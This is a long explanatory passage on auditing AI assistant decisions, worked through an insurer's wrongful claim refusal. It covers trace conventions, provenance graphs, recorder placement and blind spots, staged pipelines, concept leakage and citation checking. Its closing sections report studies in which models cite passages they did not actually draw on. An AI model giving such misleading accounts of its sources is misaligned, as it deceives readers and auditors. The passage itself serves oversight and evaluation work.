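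The names in OpenTelemetry's conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.40 added the retrieval span, and version 1.41 added a span for whole workflows. In May 2026 the conventions still had the status "Development". OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now directs readers to a separate repository for the conventions, which TrueFoundry, a software vendor, also describes as still in development. To avoid breaking existing tools, OpenTelemetry tells developers whose recording software uses version 1.36 or earlier not to switch to newer names by default. Two programs in the same company may therefore use different names for the same fact, so the insurer should save the version of the conventions with each trace.

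### From a list of steps to a graph

The insurer's software looks up the policy for every request, whatever the search returns, and could have done so before the search. Because the table lists the lookup after the search, a reader might wrongly suppose that something in the search results prompted it. The parent column doesn't show how the steps depended on each other's results either. It shows which step started which, but doesn't link the search to the model call, even though the passages from the search were passed to the model.

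Wang and colleagues deliberately leave succession out of their list of relations between steps. Timestamps show the order of the steps. A link is recorded only where somebody has established one, so two steps without a link may still be connected.

A *provenance graph* records such links. Most versions build on PROV, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. PROV distinguishes entities, such as documents, from activities, or things that happen, and from the people, organizations or programs responsible for them. It also defines three basic relations: an activity *used* an entity, an activity *generated* an entity, or one entity *was derived from* another.

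Turning a trace into a graph requires splitting its spans, because one span usually holds a step, its inputs and its result. Wang and colleagues classify a piece as an artifact if it has content that someone could compare with other content, and as an occurrence if it has an actor and a time interval. In span 4, the occurrence is the model call. It used the question, passages A, B and C, the start date and the instructions, and it generated the draft. The phrase check then used the draft and generated a pass.

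An engineer can now trace the letter back to passage B and then to the outdated document in the index. Tracing forwards from that document is just as useful, because it lets the insurer find every letter whose model call used it, including letters that never cited it.

Wang and colleagues use nine relations. Three are PROV's basic relations, and four (*update*, *trigger*, *depend on* and *invalidate*) are stronger than their PROV counterparts. The other two, *support* and *contradict*, have no counterpart in PROV, which records how things came about but does not compare their content.

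| Relation | Meaning | In the refused claim | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The software supplied an item to a step | The model call used A, B, C and the date | Log it |
| Generate | A step produced an item | The model call generated the draft | Log it |
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | The refusal restates B | Compare the texts, or take the model's word |
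| Update | A new version replaces an old one at the same address | Missing: the two wordings had separate entries in the index | Log it if the store keeps versions; otherwise infer it |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | The finished draft set off the phrase check | Log it if the software starts the step on an event; otherwise infer it |
| Depend on | A step would have gone differently without an item or an earlier step | Perhaps the model call depended on B | Run the step again with a change, or track the flow of information |
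| Support | An item's content warrants a claim or the basis for a step | B supports "burst pipes are excluded" | Judge the contents |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | A contradicts the letter's account of her policy | Judge the contents |
| Invalidate | A later item, with at least equal authority, makes a claim, stored memory or step unusable | A claims handler's finding would invalidate the refusal | Judge the contents, dates and authority |

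A step can *use* an input without *depending on* it. For example, the software can log that it gave the model ten passages, but the answer may have depended on only one, so someone who treats every passage in the context as a cause will blame too many. A *trigger* determines whether a step happens, and software that blocks a payment acts on the trigger. A dependency affects how the step goes, so a check on where the account number came from examines a dependency.

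More detailed logging doesn't close this gap. Wang and colleagues recommend that a firm expecting an audit log whole steps, which is enough for *use* and *generate*, rather than everything down to single tokens. They recommend spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay steps and on a fixed procedure for judging support.

Under these definitions, the contradiction is between passage A and the letter, which applied the old wording to a customer with a new policy. Passages A and B do not contradict each other, because each correctly describes the cover in its own period. The graph also shows a better way to store the documents. If the insurer had filed both wordings under one identifier, as successive versions of its home policy, its software could have logged an *update* when the new wording arrived. The search could then have used the start date of the customer's policy to pick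 the right version.

### Following data between organizations

A trace usually stays inside one company, although its data may have come from elsewhere and may travel further. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes recording the whole chain: a decision's inputs, its nature and its later effects, along with the organizations responsible at each point. The paper compares this with tracking goods through a supply chain.

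In one of their examples, a sensor feeds a predictive model, which writes its predictions to a data store. Another program reads the store and passes them to a second model, which takes an action. A different organization may run each part. If the sensor is faulty, the harm may appear much later and far away, in a system whose operator does not know the sensor exists.

The forward half of the chain would matter to the insurer's customer. If the refusal went into a claims history that other insurers use to set prices, a corrected letter would leave that entry in place. The insurer could correct the entry only if it had recorded where the data went.

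Singh and colleagues also connect these records with data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organization may use personal data only in ways compatible with the purposes it was collected for. A company that received the data from another firm cannot check whether its use is compatible unless it knows the conditions attached, so the provenance record should include them. Software could also use these records as it runs, for instance to filter out data past its expiry date.

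Singh and colleagues argue for decision provenance but do not build or test it, and they acknowledge the obstacles. The organizations in a chain have to keep compatible records even when their interests conflict. The records are sensitive and quickly become too complicated for most readers.

### Where to put the recorder

Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways of capturing provenance. Developers can add recording code to the application, but it captures only what they thought to include. Alternatively, the underlying platform can observe the application from outside, which is less likely to miss something but produces large, complicated records and may slow the system down. For an AI system, the main places to record are the agent framework, a proxy and the operating system.

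An *agent framework* is a code library that runs the cycle of model calls and tool calls. A recorder in the framework has access to the prompts, the agent names, the tools the agents chose, the arguments they passed and the results. Commercial products such as LangSmith, Langfuse and AgentOps work at this level. Wang and colleagues describe two research systems that do too. PROV-AGENT applies PROV's vocabulary to prompts, responses and tool use, and AgentTrace sorts its records into operational, cognitive and contextual logs.

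A framework's recorder logs tool calls but not what the tools do to carry them out. For example, an agent may ask a tool to run some tests, and the tool may start another program that edits a file and opens a network connection. The trace contains only the request and the reply. Wong and Chen point out that a command in an agent's log does not prove that the corresponding program ran.

A *proxy* is a program that all requests to a model or an outside tool pass through. It can save the exact request and response for several frameworks at once, without changing the application. At the insurer, a proxy would capture the full context and the draft, but it would miss the search, the phrase check and the final letter if they did not pass through it. If the proxy and the framework both save the same request identifier, an engineer can match their records exactly, though a match shows only that both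 describe the same request.

The operating system handles files and network connections and starts programs, so a recorder there can observe effects that the agent never reported. AgentSight does this on Linux using eBPF, a facility that runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system. It observes traffic to and from the model and matches it with the machine's activity, which it also observes. Wong and Chen call it the closest earlier system to their own ExecWeave, but did not run the two side by side.

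ExecWeave combines framework records with periodic snapshots of running programs and network connections. The snapshots work on Windows, macOS and Linux, although Wong and Chen measured them only on Linux. They often missed short-lived programs. A program that lasted about 16 milliseconds appeared in 18 of 30 trials when ExecWeave took a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, but in none when the interval was 500 milliseconds. At the longer interval, a program that lasted about a quarter of a second appeared in 13 of 30 trials. ExecWeave also records file changes, but in this mode it doesn't identify the program that made them.

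Recording slowed the jobs substantially, as Wong and Chen acknowledge. One job took 0.09 seconds without snapshots and 0.47 seconds with them, and the median increase across 30 pairs of runs was 409 per cent. Two longer jobs took 85 and 62 per cent longer. All of these jobs created many files and programs, so the percentages would not apply to an assistant that spends most of its time waiting for a remote model. Wong and Chen did not time recording in a framework or at a proxy, so their results cannot be used to rank the three places by how much recording slows a job.

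Matching the records causes further errors. The framework logs a command and the operating system logs a running program, often with no shared identifier. Matching by time alone fails when several agents work at once, and could attribute one agent's actions to another. ExecWeave's optional matching step searches a window of up to three seconds after the command and creates a link only if it finds exactly one compatible program.

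That rule fails when the right program is missing from the record. In a test where Wong and Chen left out the true program but kept one similar program, ExecWeave could link the command to the similar one. Missed snapshots can create the same situation in real use. A simpler rule based on the program's file path did as well as the full method in their tests. Every link of this kind carries a label saying that it is inferred and does not show causation. This is sensible because people readily take a line on a diagram as proof.

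Framework spans and a proxy would be enough for the refused claim, because the insurer's assistant doesn't choose commands to run. Recording in the operating system makes more sense for coding agents and other agents that can change files or start programs.

### Where the trail breaks

None of these recorders can record what happens to a request inside another company's systems. When the insurer calls an outside tool, its span covers the call, the wait and the reply. The tool's owner may keep a good trace of its own work, but the two traces can be linked only if the insurer passes on its trace identifier and the owner saves it. Wong and Chen give the example of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, where each side can record its own operations without anyone seeing the whole process.

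A contract can require the other company to supply its records, as Singh and colleagues suggest. This is difficult because the company may be writing evidence against itself, but it also has a reason to cooperate, since good records may clear it of blame. The insurer still needs assurance that nobody has altered or left out entries.

*Sub-agents*, to which another agent hands part of a task, create a similar gap inside a single machine. When two of them run in the same program, the operating system cannot distinguish their actions. The framework has to give each sub-agent its own span, record the delegating agent's span as its parent, and put the sub-agent's identifier on every tool call it makes. If a sub-agent passes on only a summary of what it read, the graph also needs a *derive* link from the summary to the original documents so that the final answer can be traced back to them.

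Human actions leave the least detailed records. Software can log that a claims handler approved a letter at 10:04, but not whether she read the policy first or asked a colleague. Singh and colleagues expect that staff will have to enter some of this by hand, because no recording system can observe an employee's intentions. An approval form could include a field for the wording the handler checked, although her entry would be a declaration, much like the model's citation.

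No span records the insurer's original mistake of leaving the old wording in the index, because no program ran when somebody failed to withdraw it. The insurer can find the omission only by comparing the index with a list of what should have happened, such as a publication schedule that gives each document's withdrawal date and the person responsible.

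## Building stages whose results can be checked

A trace can record only the steps that the system's design separates. For the refused claim, a single span covers everything the model did, from reading the customer's message to drafting the letter. No record shows which wording the model applied before writing the refusal, because no step had to output that choice.

Dividing the work into stages creates results between the input and the output that people can test. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, investigators could read how its software had classified her from moment to moment, because classification was a separate stage. The insurer could rebuild its assistant along these lines:

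| Stage | Performed by | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message | Model | Cause of damage, from a fixed list | The value is on the list, with a quotation from her message |
| Look up the policy | Code | Start date | Exactly one policy found |
| Choose the wording | Code | Policy version, a required field | Exactly one wording in force on the start date |
| Decide | Code | Covered, excluded, or refer to a person | The table of cover for that version has an entry for the cause |
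| Write the letter | Model | Letter | Outcome and cited version match the earlier results |

In the burst pipe claim, the date check selects the current wording, so last year's wording could stay in the index without affecting the decision. The check would also expose the mistake that no span recorded. If nobody had entered an end date for last year's wording, two wordings would match the policy, and the code would stop and refer the claim to a person.

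### Typed fields and ordinary code

A *typed field* accepts only certain kinds of value, such as a date or an item from a list. The model turns free text into these values, and ordinary code applies the rules to them.

*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) tests this design on a problem much like the insurer's. Code looks for the fee catalogue in force on the treatment date and stops if it finds none or more than one. It then checks quantities and forbidden combinations. For each billed item, the model decides only whether the doctor's notes support it, contradict it or leave out something required. If the model finds that the notes support or contradict the item, it must quote them, and code checks that the quotation appears there. A fixed order of precedence determines the outcome from all these findings.

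Hölter and colleagues compared this staged system with a single model call that received the whole catalogue and all the instructions. On 36 invented cases, the staged version did better with two models and worse with two others. The largest model, Gemma 4, got 35 cases right with a single call and only 28 in stages. With stages, MedGemma improved from 19 to 22 and wrongly approved 5 claims instead of 14. Across two versions of the staged system, the quotation rule overturned 21 verdicts, 19 of which had been correct. But the stages did prevent one kind of error. One single-call answer included the finding that a billed code had no applicable rule, but still approved the claim. The staged system couldn't do this, because its code derived the outcome from the findings.

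Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, tested the step of applying rules separately. They gave a model and a rule program the same details of lung cancer patients, including the stage of the disease, and had each choose the applicable treatment scenario. The program chose the same scenario as the clinicians' plans in 79.9 per cent of cases. The model, given the exact text of the rules, did so in at most 59.5 per cent, and prompting it to reason step by step did not help.

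The program depended heavily on its inputs. In a separate test, its agreement fell from 67.0 to 24.7 per cent when Lu and colleagues replaced the typed fields with a free-text profile and the model's own estimate of the stage. On one set of guideline cases, the full system agreed with the reference conclusion 96.3 per cent of the time, compared with 83.2 per cent for a single call to Qwen3-8B. On another set, it raised accuracy only from 68.8 to 69.7 per cent. Lu and colleagues tested only small models, so the gains may not carry over to the larger models behind commercial assistants.

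Every field the model fills in is another chance for error. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on 3,780 synthetic insurance claims with about 23 rules each. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 95.5 per cent of rules correctly, but got every rule right in only 36.9 per cent of claims. That is roughly the rate expected if errors were independent, since 0.955 to the power of 23 is about 0.35. Across the six models, 48 to 67 per cent of claims had a correct payout decision but at least one misjudged rule.

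The models in that test judged the rules and the payout in separate requests, so their errors on the rules did not affect their payout decisions. Checking only the decisions would have missed those errors, but a staged system would have passed them on to its code. The insurer should therefore take as many fields as it can from its database and use the model only for the rest.

The model's reason for choosing a particular value remains hidden. If a customer writes that a pipe had dripped for weeks before it gave way, the model has to choose between "burst pipe" and "gradual leak". The record shows its choice and the words it quoted, but a type check accepts either value, so it cannot detect a wrong choice.

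### Programs that the model writes

A model can write a program or formal query for an interpreter to execute, instead of filling in fields for existing rules. The insurer's model might write a database query for the home wording in force on the policy's start date. If the query left out the date condition, an engineer could see that in the saved copy, and could rerun it on the same data and get the same result.

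This approach became popular in 2023. In program-aided language, or PAL, the model breaks a problem into steps written in Python and the interpreter does the calculation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that PAL solved 72 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and was more accurate than much larger models of the time. *Logic-LM* (2023) used the same design for logic problems, with a solver in place of Python. Researchers call this design "faithful chain of thought", because the answer comes from executing the written steps.

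The guarantee holds only if the model translates the problem correctly. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes earlier work on American tax law in which a solver applied the rules without error, but the software that extracted each case's facts sometimes missed amounts or dates.

More recent results show that access to an interpreter is not enough to improve accuracy. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a small model to write a short plan in words and do everything else in Python. The trained model averaged 78.1 per cent on five sets of competition mathematics problems. The original model scored 65.0 per cent when working in words and 62.6 per cent when only prompted to use Python. A model with the same starting point and similar training that alternated between words and code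 reached 73.8 per cent, although the margins of error overlap.

In *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) improved models' performance without further training by combining code with a few worked problems. Three of their four code-enabled models outperformed matching models trained to reason at length in words. But their method mixes words with code, which makes it harder to tell where an answer came from.

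A program can appear in the record without having produced the answer. Hwang and colleagues describe models that solve a problem in words and run code only to confirm the result. Others make an arithmetic mistake in words and copy the wrong number into the program, where the interpreter can't detect the error. The insurer's model could similarly choose last year's wording and then write a query with that version number already in it.

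*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Chain of Code, in which a language model emulates the parts of a program that an ordinary interpreter cannot run. A useful record therefore has to mark which lines the interpreter executed and which values the model supplied.

A program that fails to run can serve as a warning. If a program does not return a properly formatted result within ten seconds, the system in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) counts the failure as a refusal to answer. The insurer could send such cases to a claims handler.

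Reviewing a new program for every customer would take too long. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) instead had language models write reusable rules for insurance cover, and tested the rules on sample claims. If an insurer did this, a claims manager could approve the rules once, and the model would then only fill in their fields for each customer.

### Named concepts before the outcome

Some decisions have no written rules to execute. Suppose the insurer wants to predict which claims need an inspection and has only past cases to learn from. It could train a *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. The model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "visible corrosion" or "empty house", and then uses them to predict whether the claim needs an inspection.

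If the model wrongly marks a house as unoccupied, a claims handler who knows that somebody lives there can correct that concept and get a new prediction. According to *Chat-CBM* (2025), these models are often less accurate than models that aren't divided into stages. It also remains unclear how the network recognizes corrosion in a photograph and why training gave each concept its weight in the outcome.

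Designers have recovered some accuracy by loosening the bottleneck or adding concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends the design to a language model with more than 100,000 concepts. A person could inspect only a small selection of them for any one output.

### When information gets past the named result

The main failure of these models is *concept leakage*, in which a concept's score carries information that its name does not describe. Suppose the model tends to give "visible corrosion" a score of 0.91 when the claim needs an inspection and 0.93 when it doesn't. A claims handler would read both as "yes", but the second stage can learn to use the difference. The handler then sees a plausible reason for the prediction, but not the actual one.

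*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures leakage with *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks if the model's prediction of it, Ĉ, has more mutual information with the outcome Y than the concept's true value C does, or I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). A concept can also leak information about other concepts.

The paper compares models that pass on continuous concept scores and were trained with different weights on getting the concepts right. With a weight of 1, the scores already contained extra structure related to the outcome and to another concept. With a weight of 0.01, a single concept's score strongly predicted the outcome and the other concept.

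Leakage undermines the handler's corrections too. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that replacing the model's score for a concept with the true value can make predictions worse, because it removes hidden information that the second stage relied on. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with the concepts whose true values are least related to the outcome. If the model's scores for those concepts predict the outcome better than the true values do, the scores are leaking information.

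One remedy is to train the concept stage without using the outcome, and to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats this as free of leakage by definition. But *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that yes-or-no values leak more than continuous ones. Training the stages separately probably matters more than using yes-or-no values, because a concept stage trained together with the prediction stage can still learn to mark a concept as present whenever this improves the final prediction.

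Other remedies also have drawbacks. Designers can add unnamed concepts to hold the leftover information, but nobody knows what those concepts mean. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the scores with a written description and keeps the two stages independent. Some models also have a direct path from the input to the outcome, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) cautions that closing this path can substantially reduce accuracy.

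In the rebuilt insurance assistant, the code that decides the claim reads only the fields its author specified, so it cannot pick up hidden cues. The model that writes the letter could still pick them up if it receives the customer's whole message and the search results. Lu and colleagues' system has this weakness, because the model that writes the treatment plan receives the full patient record as well as the rules' result. The insurer could give its letter-writing model only the decision, the clause and the customer's name. The letter would then follow the decision more reliably, but it could not answer the customer's other questions.

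### The case for a single call

A system that isn't divided into stages is easier to build, and strong models now apply many rules well. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on construction insurance clauses with exceptions nested inside exceptions. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 answered 56 of 58 questions correctly. In April, it and two versions of Claude Opus answered all 58 correctly, along with 16 new ones. On 20 harder questions, GPT-5.4 answered all 20 correctly in one setting and 19 in another.

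Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which built the rule engine they compared with these models. The engine was right every time, but they checked its answers against their own encoding of the rules, and a non-lawyer wrote the insurance questions. Their stronger argument is that rules in code change only when somebody edits them, whereas a model can change while keeping the same name. GPT-5.4 improved this way, and a model can also get worse. Code applies rules consistently even when the rules are wrong, so a wrong date in the insurer's table would affect every customer whose policy fell in that period.

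Using stages doesn't have to add much delay. Lu and colleagues' system made about two model calls per case. On one set of cases it took 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds for a single call. On another set it took 15 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for a single call. A design that split the first task among several cooperating models instead of using code made about 20 calls and took two and a half minutes, with roughly the same accuracy.

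Flexibility is the greater loss. A fixed list of causes may have no suitable entry for a pipe that burst while a builder was moving it. A single model can respond to that customer even if nobody foresaw the case. But *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) warns that a single call has no structured way to deal with missing information, and may miss a decisive fact that it has to derive. The policy version is such a fact, because it follows from two dates and is not stated in the customer's message.

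The stages are worth using for refusals, as long as the list of causes includes "other" and "unclear" and the code sends cases with either label to a claims handler. The insurer can count how often the model chooses these labels and add new causes when the number rises.

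## Checking whether the cited sources support the answer

The rebuilt assistant can check its letter because an earlier stage has determined which version of the policy applies. Most assistants that search documents have no such stage. They write free-form text with sources attached, and someone has to compare the text with the sources.

### How an answer gets its citations

In the usual design, the software numbers the retrieved passages, places them in the context and instructs the model to end each sentence with the number of a passage that supports it. The model generates these numbers the same way it generates the rest of the text. Ordinary code can confirm that a cited passage was in the context, which rules out an invented source, but not that the passage supports the sentence.

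Alternatively, the model writes the answer without citations, and a separate program then looks for a passage that matches each sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, a paper on systems that answer from retrieved documents, that such citations cannot reflect how the model arrived at its answer, because the program chooses them afterwards. A citation that the model writes as it goes might reflect this, but is not guaranteed to. A third method is to choose the sources before the model answers. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*, which concerns questions about hospital stays, tested all three methods. In its version of the third, the model had to answer from a specified set of sentences in the patient's notes.

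### Scoring an answer one statement at a time

To check the citations, someone splits the answer into separate factual statements and judges whether the passages cited for each one support it. Splitting matters because the source may contain only some of the facts in a sentence. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a study of the summaries that Google places above its search results, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) had a language model break each summary into single facts and replace pronouns with names, so that each statement made sense by itself. Two annotators checked 1,379 of these statements and found only 24 faulty ones. But the model had left out 273 facts, about a sixth of the total, so the later steps could not check them.

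*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two measures of citation quality as part of the ALCE benchmark. In most of its tests, ALCE treats each sentence as one statement, and it scores citations with a model trained to decide whether one text entails another.

*Citation recall* is the share of statements that have at least one citation and whose cited passages together entail them. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that are correct. A citation is correct if its statement passes the recall test and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone doesn't entail the statement but the other cited passages together do.

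Suppose the insurer's refusal letter makes four statements with six citations.

| Statement in the letter | Passages cited | What the passages contain | Supported? | Correct citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The home policy excludes burst pipes | B | B excludes them | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Photographs of the damage help us review a claim | A, C | C recommends photographs; A does not mention them | Yes | 1 of 2 |
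| The complaints team handles disputes about burst pipes | B, C | B excludes burst pipes; C sends disputes about exclusions to the complaints team | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| We will reply within ten days | C | C gives no time limit | No | 0 of 1 |

Citation recall is 3/4, or 75 per cent, and citation precision is 4/6, or 67 per cent. Both citations for the statement about the complaints team count towards precision because neither passage is enough without the other. Passage A doesn't count for the statement about the photographs because passage C supports it by itself. The statement that burst pipes are excluded gets a full score, although it is the one that makes the letter wrong.

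A bad answer can also score highly. A system could score almost perfectly by copying the first passage it found and citing it, so Gao and colleagues measured fluency and correctness as well.

They also compared the two main ways of citing. On ambiguous factual questions, the ChatGPT of 2023 had a citation recall of 73.6 per cent when it cited passages as it wrote. When it answered from memory and a search program added the citations, recall fell to 26.7 per cent, although the answers were almost as accurate. But the model answering from memory had not received any passages, so the comparison changed two things at once. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) kept the answers the same and changed only the model that cited. On answers by Llama-3.1-70B, a much smaller model trained to add citations had lower recall than Llama itself (54.8 against 61.4 per cent)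 but higher precision (65.9 against 58.1 per cent), so adding citations afterwards doesn't have to make them worse overall.

A system can also use the scores to choose between drafts. When Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, average recall rose from 73.6 to 84.8 per cent. Human raters also found the citations better, which matters because selecting answers by their recall is bound to raise the average. The insurer could do the same with its letters, but each letter would need several model calls.

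### Error rates in deployed assistants

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a tool that runs this kind of check on medical answers. The researchers used it to test seven language models on 800 common questions, covering 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50 to 90 per cent of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and some contradicted them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported. The rates for whole responses are higher because a single unsupported statement means the response is not fully supported. Doctors' independent assessments backed these findings.

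Two studies from 2026 examined Google's AI Overviews, which more than two billion people see. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April and extracted 98,020 statements from the overviews that appeared. The cited pages did not support 11.0 per cent of the statements. They did not mention the fact in 7.0 per cent of all statements, contradicted 2.7 per cent, and conflicted with each other on 1.4 per cent. The study left out social media pages, which Google cites often, so some of the missing facts may have been on those pages.

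*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found a much higher rate in overviews on medical questions. About half of the 24,060 statements had citations that the automatic judge could score, and 52.9 per cent of those lacked support. A further 20.8 per cent of all statements were factual but had no citation.

The studies differed in their topics and judges, and also in how they paired statements with sources. Xu and colleagues compared each statement with every page that the overview cited, whereas *Does the Citation Matter?* compared it only with its own citations. The second test is stricter, because the right source may be elsewhere in the list, and it is the one readers apply when they click the link beside a sentence. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in assistants such as ChatGPT, the support for a substantial share of statements was in a page cited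 elsewhere in the response. For other statements, it was in a search result that the assistant never cited. It is unclear how much of the gap between 11.0 and 52.9 per cent the difference in pairing explains.

Results also vary widely for research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports figures from two benchmarks. On 100 doctoral-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. On 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality.

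In some of these systems, several agents handle the material before the report is finished, so any of them may have introduced a wrong citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) therefore samples sentences from each agent in three open-source research systems, discards those that need no citation, and calculates an error rate for each agent.

### How reliable the automatic judges are

All these rates depend on an automatic judge, and researchers test such judges against people. In 2023, ALCE's judge agreed with human raters 85.1 per cent of the time on recall and 77.6 per cent on precision. Newer judges often do better. Xu and colleagues had two annotators review 100 of their judge's verdicts, 20 for each label, and estimated that the judge was right 95.6 per cent of the time. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with two annotators and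 found agreement of 80.4 to 95.0 per cent.

People also disagree about whether a source supports a statement. In a trial round of that audit, the two annotators agreed on 87.8 per cent of 49 statements. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) used 70 pairs of medical statements and quotations. The judge agreed with one annotator on 91.4 per cent of the pairs and with the other on 88.6 per cent. The annotators agreed with each other on 91.4 per cent. Most disagreements were over whether a quotation supported a statement fully or only in part.

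Judges can be too strict or too lenient. In all 14 disagreements between the judge and an annotator in *Verifiable by Construction*, the judge was stricter. Xu and colleagues' judge made two errors in its 100 verdicts, both too lenient. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) lists other known faults of language models as judges, including a preference for their own output and sensitivity to a text's length.

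Paying for a stronger judge may not help much. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges on 624 pairs and found no statistically clear difference in how well they judged factual support. However, a panel of six language models supplied the reference answers, so the test could miss errors that language models share.

Even an accurate judge wrongly flags many statements when most are supported. Suppose the insurer checks 1,000 statements, of which 100 lack support, with a judge that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds. The judge catches 95 of the unsupported statements but also flags 45 of the 900 supported ones. Nearly a third of its 140 flags are wrong, and an insurer that counted them all would estimate an error rate of 14 per cent when the true rate is 10. To correct the estimate, a claims handler should read random samples of both the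 flagged and the passed statements.

### A supporting passage that does not apply

Passage B passes the support test even though it no longer applies. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific statement, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Adequacy depends on factors such as how current the source is and the authority of the institution behind it.

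*LegalCiteTrust* (2026) makes a similar division in a test of Chinese legal research reports, with separate labels for whether a citation exists, whether it is faithful to the source and whether it is applicable. Its automatic judge agreed well with a human expert, with an overall kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.

A judge that checks only for matching content can accept an outdated source. One overview in Xu and colleagues' data gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars ceremony. One cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave only the ceremony's usual length. The judge labelled the statement "vague", which counts as supported.

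Choosing more reputable sources does not solve this. The websites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. But Xu and colleagues found that a source's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the statement. The insurer's old wording came from the insurer itself, which is the best authority on what its policies cover.

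A judge that reads only passage B can't detect that it is out of date, because B was written before its replacement. The rebuilt assistant's date check would catch this. Preferring the newest document would not be a safe substitute for that check, because B could be the right source for a customer whose policy began under the old wording.

### A source that the model did not use

A cited passage can be current, authoritative, and supportive of a statement without being where the model got it. The model may have produced the statement from its training data and then cited whichever passage looked closest, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*. They define a citation as *faithful* only if the passage was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

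Conversely, a model sometimes draws on a passage but distorts it. Wang and colleagues call the result an attributable hallucination. The citation correctly identifies where the statement came from, but the passage does not support it.

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to give cited answers. They gave it real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. After the model answered, they took a few words it had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The added words conveyed nothing by themselves, so the researchers took a citation of the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization.

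Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12 per cent of cases when the passage was chosen at random, 57 per cent when the model had rated it as relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the 63 to 70 per cent of runs in which the original words reappeared in the new answer.

The experiment by Wallat and colleagues shows that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but not that the model ignored the original passage when it first wrote the answer. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness. The test also assumes that adding the words does not change how the model reaches its answer, which they acknowledge they did not verify.

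Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and got lower rates. They added four words from the answer to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that statement. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of statements on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 2.9 per cent on a set built from other web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode, the model gave the same answer but now cited the summary.

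The researchers also ran a control without the added words, which the original experiment lacked. It mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for another statement. Without the added words, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer every time. The rate of 79 to 90 per cent with the added words therefore came from how the researchers had chosen the passages, and was not evidence of frequent post-rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the statement in question, the added words accounted for 10.6 to 19.7 per cent.

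Khan and Bhuyan mention a more innocent explanation for their results, which is that once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. They also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited measurably more faithfully, although the test could have missed an improvement of less than about seven percentage points.

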